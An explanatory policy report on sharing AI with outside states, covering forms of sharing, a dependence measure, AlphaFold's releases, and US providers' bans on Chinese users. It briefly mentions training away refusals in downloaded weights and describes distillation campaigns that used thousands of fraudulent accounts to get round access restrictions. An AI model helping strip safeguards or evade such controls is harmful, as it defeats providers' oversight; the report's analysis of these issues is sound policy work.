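# Sharing AI outputs, access, weights, compute or decision rights with outside states

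## What an AI project could give to outside states

International AI sharing is the transfer of advanced AI, or of the goods and money it produces, from the few countries with developers that build it to the many without them. A developer or its government might hand over a finished product, sell access to a model, give away the model itself, lend computing power, or grant foreign governments a vote on what the developer builds and releases. Policy writers usually call all of these benefit sharing. If the giver later changes its mind, the recipient's position depends heavily on which form the sharing took. Some forms also spread capabilities that most governments would rather contain, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

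Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An outside state neither hosts nor controls the firms or project that build them. The host state is the one whose law governs the developer and that can order it to stop serving others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a similar term, "AI middle power", for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model's creation, but whose market or regulatory activity gives it some influence over how companies deploy the model. Many outside states have less influence than these middle powers.

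### Training, weights and compute

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. To train it, developers use chips to run these numbers over a body of text, compare the resulting guess at each next word fragment with the actual one, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts some of the largest known training sets at more than 15 trillion fragments, equivalent to roughly 128 million books. The numbers at the end of training are the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further on local-language text or by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

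Compute is the processing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference. Each request costs very little compared with training, but requests continue for as long as the model is in use, and developers have found that using more compute on a single answer improves results in mathematics and reasoning. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They also cite a projection, already old for this field, that one training run might take $1 billion of compute by 2027.

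*AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers warehouses of specialised chips that draw as much power as small cities.

### Why two countries

Most of those warehouses are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute built since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models.

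A broader count of models gives the rest of the world a slightly larger share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models released by American organisations in 2025, 30 by Chinese ones, 5 by South Korean ones, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Researchers pick the notable models by hand, so the numbers are a rough guide. They still show that companies do most of the work, having produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models on their own, while universities produced one on their own.

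Much of this comes down to money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. Few governments could match that, and Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing, have not tried. Epoch AI found that they held marginal positions by May 2025, after big technology companies, most of them American, had overtaken public laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that five of those companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

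China is second to the United States in AI, but it is much closer in model performance than in private investment or computing hardware. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Stanford index, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but the American lead in model performance at under three percentage points. The investment figures exclude state money. US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. An outside state that hopes to rent large amounts of compute will therefore mostly be dealing with Americans.

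### If there were only one seller

An outside state today can buy from several AI firms. If one raises its prices or closes its service in a region, a ministry can move its work to another, with some trouble. But almost every state other than the two leaders uses frontier AI through foreign companies' online services, as *Sovereign by necessity?* points out, so continued access depends on those firms' commercial decisions and their governments' regulatory decisions. A US order of June 2026, for example, cut off foreign users. Competition among firms does not protect customers when one host state can give the same instruction to every firm on its soil.

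A single project would be one organisation that alone builds the most capable AI, either a national programme or a joint venture of several states. Various people have drawn up plans for one. It would have no rival sellers at that level, so outside states would choose between its terms and a weaker model from elsewhere. The usual argument for leaving access to the market would also lose its basis, because competition has produced falling prices and good free models. Writing about the market as it stood in January 2025, Dennis and colleagues say that continued price cuts and the survival of strong open models may depend on the market staying competitive. No single project exists, so any claim about how one would behave is extrapolated from a market with several firms.

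### Five forms of sharing

What could such a project, or a small group of firms in one country, actually give?

An AI project could give outside states its outputs, meaning the finished results of an AI system. For example, if the project's model designed a malaria drug, the project could send the formula to every health ministry that asked, without sharing the AI itself. Money the system earns also counts as an output. The best-known scheme for sharing such money is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a significant fraction of world economic output.

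An AI project could sell or subsidise metered access. For example, a tax office could send the letters it receives to a model on the provider's servers, get back draft replies, and pay by the volume of text. Its software would connect to the model through an application programming interface (API). Stanford HAI counts 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as available through an API, more than by any other route. The price is small for an office but can be high for individuals in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18 at the time, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, though prices were falling fast.

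An AI project could give outside states its model's weights. It could publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or give them to one government under contract. A university that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines and retrain it for a language the developer ignored.

A compute allotment is a quota of chips or processing time. A national laboratory might receive a fixed number of hours each year in a shared data centre and use them to run somebody else's model or train its own. Physicists from many countries share the machines at CERN in a similar way. An allotment can also consist of physical chips shipped to the recipient.

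Decision rights are a binding say in what the project builds, releases or withholds, such as a seat on a board that must approve a new model before the project releases it. A state could hold such a seat without receiving any other help, or receive every other form of help without holding a seat. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this from a claim to a say in how others govern it, which they think is probably also sound.

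### The GovAI typology

These five forms rearrange a scheme from a 2025 report by Dennis and colleagues, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The report defines benefit sharing as any effort to bring the economic and social gains from AI to more countries, or to bring them there sooner. It sorts the options by their place in the chain of production. Upstream options share the resources for building AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. The next options give access to the finished systems through applications, APIs or open models. Downstream options share the financial proceeds, which a company could give away or a government could tax and redistribute.

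People want AI to be shared with outside states for at least three reasons. The first is growth and development in poorer countries, where the gains from AI might otherwise arrive late or not at all. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state may share AI to win partners and markets, reward countries that adopt safety standards, strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or persuade others that they don't need to race.

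The racing argument is the most interesting of these and the least secure. If a lagging state trusts that it will receive a share of the benefits, it may do better to cut its own AI spending than to risk trying to catch up. But Dennis and colleagues also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which technology transfers can have the opposite effect. The transfers narrow the gap and improve the laggard's chances, so it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. On this reasoning, transferring money or medicines is a safer way to ease a race than transferring technology.

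The authors then raise five difficulties for any scheme:

- Sharing may be redundant, because markets spread AI anyway. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times by early 2025.
- It may be intractable. Rich states have long failed to meet the UN target of 0.7% of national income for aid, which only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023, and one resource is of little use without the others.
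- It may increase risk, by putting dangerous abilities into more hands or by adding competitors who skimp on safety testing.
- Other geopolitical goals may constrain it. States are likely to be least willing to share when AI matters most to their security.
- It may become a tool of coercion.

If many sellers already supply everyone through the market, official sharing adds little and no seller has much to threaten with. If supply narrows to one host state, sharing adds a great deal, but the host state also gains more leverage from threatening to end it. Dennis and colleagues describe two routes to coercion. A leading state could impose new trade controls and then offer to relax them in return for concessions, so the recipient would gain only what it would have had anyway. Or a supplier could maintain a generous arrangement for years, until public services depend on its model, and then threaten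 to revoke it.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think the danger lies in the idea of sharing itself, which "may mirror dependency". They point to global health, where countries that supply genetic samples for research rarely receive the resulting pandemic products, and they call for mechanisms that distribute decision-making power or independence as well as benefits. They hope that a large customer such as India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, could bargain for better terms. This is plausible for India, but it does not help countries whose business AI companies can easily do without.

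This complaint is a good reason to count decision rights as a separate form of sharing. Near its end, the GovAI report names "Sharing Governance" as a possible additional form, meaning fuller representation of poorer countries in international agreements on AI. A binding vote inside the project that builds the model is much stronger. The five forms also split GovAI's category of access in two, because a supplier can withdraw access to an API but can't recall a downloaded model. They leave out training programmes and shared data, which are useful but which no frontier developer is specially placed to provide. Proceeds count as outputs, along with drugs and services. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the report under the same title, concede that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may do nothing for self-determination.

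*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars, which are redistribution of gains, transfer of technology, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third fits awkwardly in a list of things to share, because non-proliferation can't be given to a state. It works better as a test, applied to every item on the list, of whether sharing that item would spread dangerous capabilities.

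### Four questions about any arrangement

The forms of sharing differ in who can withdraw them and how fast. An API provider can close an account within a day, and its government can make it do so, but nobody can withdraw published model weights. A supplier can withdraw compute if the chips are in its own data centre, but not if they are in the recipient's. A vote is harder to classify. A treaty may guarantee it for decades, but international commitments often lack strong enforcement, and the state that hosts the project could ignore the result.

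If an AI project stops sharing with an outside state, the state can still use any drug formulas or model weights it has already received, though it will not receive the next model. If the project closes the state's API account, the state is left with software that has nothing to connect to and staff trained on a tool they can no longer use.

What a recipient can build depends on what it is given. With API access, it can build applications on a model that someone else controls. With the weights, it can change the model. A compute quota allows the most in principle, including training a new model from scratch, but recipients often build the least with it because they lack the engineers and data to use the chips.

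The things an AI project could share differ in how much harm the recipient, or a thief, could do with them. Theft is a risk even when the recipient is friendly, because an unfriendly government could steal from a friendly one with poor computer security. Someone who steals an API password can use the model only until the provider notices, and under whatever safeguards the provider runs, while a thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model for good.

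### Dependence as a sum

The first three questions bear on a single quantity, dependence: how much a state would lose, and for how long, if a supplier stopped supplying it. Suppose the supply ends today. For some months the state has no working substitute, and each month it loses whatever the supply was worth, less whatever it managed to keep. Then a substitute starts to work. If the substitute is worse, a smaller monthly loss continues. Dependence is the total:

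$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t + \sum_{t=T+1}^{H} S_t$$

*L* is the value lost in month *t* while there is no substitute, *T* is the number of months until one works, *S* is the substitute's monthly shortfall against the original, and *H* is the last month that the state's planners care about. *L* includes the cost of switching. If the substitute is as good as the original, the second sum is zero. If no substitute works, the first sum runs to *H*.

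*D* is the loss if a cut-off happens. To get an expected loss, a planner has to multiply *D* by the probability of a cut-off, which will be mostly guesswork when the decision belongs to a foreign government. *D* is useful even without that step, because it roughly limits what the foreign government can extract by threatening a cut-off. A government that believes the threat, and cares only about the material loss, would accept any demand that made it lose less than *D*.

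Sovereign AI proposals usually measure what a country controls rather than *D*. *Sovereign AI* (2025), for example, defines a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum over four pillars, including data. The two measures can disagree. A country that owns almost nothing but could change suppliers within a week has a low sovereignty score and a small *D*, while a country with good data centres that depends on one irreplaceable foreign model has a high score and a large *D*.

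*T* also depends on the choices states make. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which has planned around promised benefits may be more vulnerable after their withdrawal than before they began, and the sum shows how. A ministry that has dismissed its translators loses more each month than one that kept them, and a country that closed its own AI laboratory has to reopen it before *T* can start to shrink. A bargain meant to calm a race, in which the lagging state cuts its own research in return for a share of the benefits, would lengthen *T* for the states that kept to it.

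## AlphaFold: sharing results, a server and a model

AlphaFold is a series of AI models that predict the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, has shared them in three of the forms described above. It gave away a database of predictions, ran a free server that made new predictions on request, and released weights, first to everyone and later only to academics who applied. The supplier and the task stayed nearly the same, so most of the difference in what recipients got comes from the form of sharing.

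### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a drug designer who knows the shape can look for a molecule that fits it. Finding one structure by experiment can take months or years and may cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, which are cheap to read from DNA.

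AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, without an experiment. At an international competition in 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods, which few people in the field had expected.

### The free database and the first model

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021. On 22 July, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research organisation funded by more than 20 governments, opened a free database of predicted protein structures (EMBL-EBI, *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*, 2021). It began with more than 350,000 structures, including those of nearly every human protein. Over the next year, the partners added the full protein sets of 27 more organisms, 17 of them connected with neglected tropical diseases (Stroe, 2022). On 28 July 2022, the database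 grew from almost 1 million structures to over 200 million (Stroe, *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science*, 2022).

### AlphaFold 3 and the protest

AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company it had spun out in 2021. The model could predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs, information that pharmaceutical companies will pay for. This time DeepMind published a paper but no code or weights. According to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*, outsiders could use the model only on DeepMind's website, only for non-commercial work and only for certain types of prediction.

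Scientists protested that nobody could properly check or reproduce the results without the code and weights, and that the lack of direct access was holding up drug discovery, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. DeepMind replied that the server balanced research access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using the model to design drugs. Developers of general models, by contrast, usually block abilities for safety. But DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024.

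The AlphaFold 3 release was narrower than the one in 2021. Anyone could download the code, but only academics could ask for the weights, and DeepMind decided whether to grant each request. Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024) reports that approval took two or three days. The terms of use, as reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), also restrict the model's predictions to non-commercial use by non-commercial bodies, such as universities and government agencies. A health ministry could therefore use a predicted structure that a local drugmaker could not.

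Two years later, these terms still bind people who only study the model. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tests whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different kinds of chip. The team published its predictions under DeepMind's non-commercial terms, which also cover the tables and figures computed from those predictions. Anyone who wants to rerun the test has to get the weights from DeepMind.

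The protest partly worked. DeepMind had described the model in a journal, so other scientists could embarrass it by pointing out what was missing. Most governments have no comparable leverage over a foreign AI company.

### Who uses it

The database has had over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold*. Those low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people but only about a third of the users. They include China and India, so the share from the poorest states must be smaller still.

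Use is also more widespread than the ability to build on what DeepMind released. Looking up a structure takes a browser and an internet connection, while running or adapting the model takes specialised chips and skilled staff. In *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026) cite a DeepMind citation analysis that found researchers in poorer countries under-represented both in developing such tools and in applying them. They attribute this to scarce computing power, unreliable electricity, slow internet and a shortage of trained staff and teachers. Several of them work for DeepMind or EMBL, which have little reason to understate the reach of what they released.

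### What it did for research

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with those that did not. Only 8% of about 570,000 well-documented proteins had one before AlphaFold, so the predictions added little new information about that group and a great deal about the rest. Relative to the others, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40%. Early-stage drug testing did not shift towards them in the first three years, although the drug data are noisy and companies keep much of this work private.

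A second study had more favorable results. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

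That increase is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's finding that the total rate of experimental structures has barely changed since 2021. Perhaps busy laboratories were the first to adopt AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite research by Yu that found this, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson concede that they can't rule it out. The comparison between proteins is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on which laboratories chose to adopt AlphaFold. On that evidence, the database has changed what scientists study but not yet which drugs they try to make.

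### How long it took to copy

While AlphaFold 3 was closed, other groups were rebuilding it from the published paper. The preprint for Boltz-1, a fully open model of the same type, appeared on 20 November 2024, about six months after AlphaFold 3 and nine days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, keeping it on a server would have delayed open access to a model of this type by about six months.

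Matching AlphaFold 3's quality took longer. By February 2026 similar models had come close to its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. In May, Buntz (2026) wrote in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that several open models roughly matched it on standard tests of how proteins bind drug-like molecules. The benchmarking study, from the same month, found AlphaFold 3 still better at predicting structures, but noted that Boltz-2 has features AlphaFold 3 lacks, including one that estimates how strongly a drug binds to its target. In terms of the dependence sum, a state cut off from AlphaFold 3 at launch would have waited about six months for a substitute, then faced a shrinking shortfall in quality for another year or more.

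The open copies also come with fewer conditions. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to speed up both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The team says it will publish the weights of its Boltz-2 version but not its AlphaFold 3 version.

Most of the copying happened in the United States and China, which already lead in AI. Boltz came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Chinese company ByteDance has its own model, described in *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Other states got a substitute because foreign developers chose to publish one. Copying was also easier because the main training data, the experimental structures, are public and DeepMind had described its method in detail. Developers of frontier language models seldom publish their training data or detailed methods, so six months is probably too optimistic an estimate of how quickly anyone could replace one of their models.

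### Open and closed successors

Isomorphic, DeepMind's sister company, has since stopped publishing its methods. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it keeps for itself and its partners. The company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in a test of unfamiliar drug and protein pairs. Nobody outside has replicated these results, and no Isomorphic drug has yet reached a human patient, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Isomorphic's 27-page technical report gives little idea of how the system works. "We know nothing of the details," said Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold. But Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thought open teams could match IsoDDE using data already available.

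Some governments have invested in the company that owns the closed system. When Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion that November, the investors included the UK Sovereign AI Fund, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Shares give investors a claim on profits but not necessarily any right to use IsoDDE, and most outside states couldn't afford a meaningful stake.

Open models have also advanced. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), an American research organisation, released a free model called ESMFold2 and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, about five times as many as AlphaFold's database held in 2022. Biohub says ESMFold2 leads standard tests of how proteins bind to one another and to antibodies. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so it is hard to tell how the two models compare. A state can now look up an ordinary protein in at least two free sources, but it may have to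 deal with Isomorphic for the most commercially valuable predictions or accept worse ones.

### Outputs that last and outputs that need supply

A predicted structure, like a drug formula, is a lasting output, because a laboratory that has copied the file keeps it whatever DeepMind does later. A prediction service is a continuing output, because it is useful only while somebody runs it. If DeepMind had shut down the AlphaFold 3 server in the summer of 2024, users would have kept their old predictions but been unable to make new ones.

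Copies of a database last, but they can go out of date. AlphaFold's database gives some indication of how much this matters, because its structures went without a general update from 2022 until late 2025. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, compared its 20,504 human entries with the protein sequences that biologists accepted in June 2025, and found that 631, about 3%, no longer matched. One was a zinc transporter linked to a deficiency in newborn babies. Its corrected sequence contained about 50 extra amino acids, which noticeably changed the predicted shape. For yeast, under 0.1% of entries were mismatched.

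After about four years without updates, roughly 3% of the human entries were outdated. Users could correct these themselves. Tsitsa and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on the corrected zinc-transporter sequence, and another group set up a service called AlphaSync to remodel outdated entries. Public weights made the first of these corrections possible without DeepMind's help. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database's makers brought it up to date in November 2025. They also announced that they would retire the old API the following June. Laboratories with downloaded files could ignore this change, but anyone whose software queried the database live had to rewrite that software.

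### Does a free database create dependence?

Some critics of benefit sharing argue that handing out finished results keeps the recipients dependent on the giver. They have a point, because a database contains only the predictions its makers chose to include. DeepMind and EMBL covered many neglected diseases, but they decided which ones. If a Ugandan laboratory sequences a new strain of a parasite, the altered protein won't be in a database built from an older catalogue, so the laboratory needs a model to predict its structure. It can run AlphaFold 2 from the shared weights on its own machines, if it has suitable ones, or use a server for as long as the owner allows.

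This limits what the database can be used for, but dependence is a matter of how much a user would lose if access were withdrawn. A prepared user would lose very little without the database and more without a server, even though a server can be used to answer many more questions.

A free supply of results could create dependence if recipients let their own skills lapse. Hill and Stein see little sign of this so far. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment, and many used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. This may not last, since scientists trained in experimental methods may simply prefer to keep using them. Hill and Stein also mention work by Qian, which found researchers moving away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

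Countries with hardly any structural biologists have fewer skills to lose, and AlphaFold's predictions may help them develop some. BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit, taught 20 researchers to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025, according to its co-founder Nji (2026) in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology*. The software was free, but BioStruct-Africa couldn't afford to teach everyone who wanted to learn it. *Supporting structural biologists in Africa requires resources and capacity building* reports that a workshop the group ran in Cameroon in October 2024 drew five times as many applicants as it had seats.

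## Company bans on use from China and the copying of model outputs

The AlphaFold 3 server offered a free, narrow form of metered access. Paid access to a general language model works in much the same way, but with more checks. The model stays in the provider's data centre, so the provider can decide at each request whether to keep serving the customer.

Two American companies have used this power against users in China. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cut off developers there in 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extended its ban in 2025 to Chinese-owned firms anywhere. Metered access also appears to have leaked most in China, because American companies accuse Chinese ones of using a model's answers to train rival models.

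### The terms of metered access

Providers check where a customer's requests come from, and OpenAI also blocks users whose payment methods come from outside its supported countries. The location checks are crude. According to OpenAI's *I'm travelling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, people who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while they travel elsewhere, and the errors can continue after they get home.

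OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. To enforce these rules, a provider needs records of who sent what. Anthropic says it used data attached to requests to trace some suspicious accounts to individual researchers at a Chinese company. A provider could examine a finance ministry's requests just as closely and learn a good deal about what its officials are working on.

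Most providers charge by the token, or word fragment. They also retire old models from time to time. Requests to a retired model fail, so customers have to move to a newer one, which may answer differently enough that they must rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests.

A provider can change nearly all of this without customers' agreement. A large customer may negotiate a contract that fixes the price for a year or guarantees notice before a model is retired, but ordinary customers accept terms that the provider can rewrite. Customers may not notice a change. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised after a backlash over a silent downgrade of its Fable 5 model, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Someone running downloaded weights does not face this risk, because their copy does not change.

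A provider can't keep offering access on its own when its government orders it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended the affected models for all users after the US order of June 2026. By contrast, the companies themselves chose to impose the bans on use from China described here.

### OpenAI's country list and the 2024 cutoff

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists nearly 190 places where customers may use its API, and warns that OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used anywhere else. The list includes poor and war-torn countries such as Afghanistan, Yemen and South Sudan, but omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. OpenAI publishes no separate list of unsupported countries, and the supported list gives no reasons, so a government that wanted its country added would have to guess what OpenAI required.

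Until 2024, developers in China could use OpenAI's API, although China was not on the company's list of supported countries and the Chinese government had long blocked the ChatGPT app. In June of that year OpenAI said it would start to enforce the list, and in July it blocked API traffic from China. It gave no specific reason, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had forced it to act, according to GZERO Media.

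OpenAI's block was incomplete because Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Microsoft said customers in Hong Kong could keep using them through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft also published a guide for mainland users on moving to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. A second seller with its own right to supply the same model helps protect an outside state against a decision by the first seller, but not against a government that both sellers must obey.

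### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can get around a country-based ban by registering a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that Chinese companies were doing this to use its services, and bars any organisation under the control of a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country, wherever the firms operate.

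OpenAI had cut off China in 2024, but Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic added a test of ownership, which The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, said could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. The companies could also use Claude to improve their own models and then compete with American and allied firms. Anthropic, a private company, was making foreign policy with this rule, which it presented as part of its commitment to making advanced AI serve democratic interests. In the same post, it argued for strong export controls.

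The rule also affects third countries. On a plain reading, it covers Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden but majority-owned by China's Geely, although Anthropic may not apply it there. Sweden's government has no say in this. Even if a state is on every provider's list of supported countries, some of its largest employers could be unable to buy a particular model because of who owns them.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

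OpenAI and Google restrict access by location. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Current rules block direct access to a few of the strongest models but do not generally stop Chinese-owned firms from buying advanced AI.

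OpenAI and Google both confirmed the sales. OpenAI told the newspaper that nationality alone should not decide access, and that it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and monitor for misuse. The month before, it had suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users on suspicion that they were copying its model, and had reported the activity to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* says that OpenAI mentioned the suspension after the newspaper contacted it. Google said its tools were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid model copying, and conceded that geographic limits are only partly effective.

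Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious". Unlike OpenAI, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, no matter where the firms log in from.

McGuire has a point that location reveals very little about who will end up using the answers. But an ownership rule is harder to apply, since the provider has to trace shareholders through several layers of companies, and it penalizes countries that have done nothing except accept Chinese investment. OpenAI's alternative is to admit the customer and watch what it does. That depends on OpenAI noticing misuse in time, and the suspension suggests it sometimes notices only after the copying has started.

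### How answers become a model

The copying technique is called distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It resembles ordinary training, except that each example from the teacher already shows the student how to do the task. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make small, cheap versions for customers, but the dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

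*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and official documents on distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The review found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. The student never acquires all the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips, but it can acquire selected skills and cost less to run. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appealed to companies short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

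In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an account of how they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model further. OpenAI had released o1 that September, two months after it blocked API traffic from China, so the answers had reached Shanghai despite the block. Closing whatever account produced the answers would not have allowed OpenAI to take back the examples.

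The main advantage of metered access for a cautious provider is that the provider can withdraw it. Distillation weakens this advantage because a customer that has saved enough answers keeps part of the capability even after the provider withdraws the service.

### The allegations of 2026

The most detailed allegations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese developers of drawing more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later told Congress that it believed Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through around 25,000 fake accounts.

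OpenAI made a similar complaint but gave no comparable totals. It told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In April the US government alleged industrial-scale campaigns by foreign groups, most of them in China. China called the accusation "slander", according to a headline in the news digest Up to Speed (2026).

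Chinese officials were milder in private when US Commerce Department staff raised the subject in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, a US official told Reuters. That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against firms whose copying amounted to theft. By mid-October, the US had not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

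The companies have said less than their government. Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the Financial Times, and Baidu declined to comment. Alibaba also did not respond to Reuters. The fullest defence of the Chinese developers comes from two unnamed people familiar with their work. They told Reuters that distillation was only one cause of the developers' progress, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

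### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that somebody sent this traffic is fairly good, because Anthropic runs the servers and could see the requests. It says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, with some corroboration from other firms that saw the same activity. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, since Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than records they could check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for the export controls that restrict them. That doesn't make the allegation false, and Anthropic would risk embarrassment if it had invented the allegation and its partners disagreed.

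It is much harder to show that copying explains China's progress. Anthropic says the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But a count of exchanges does not measure how much the copied answers improved a model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the accused companies could run that test on their own models.

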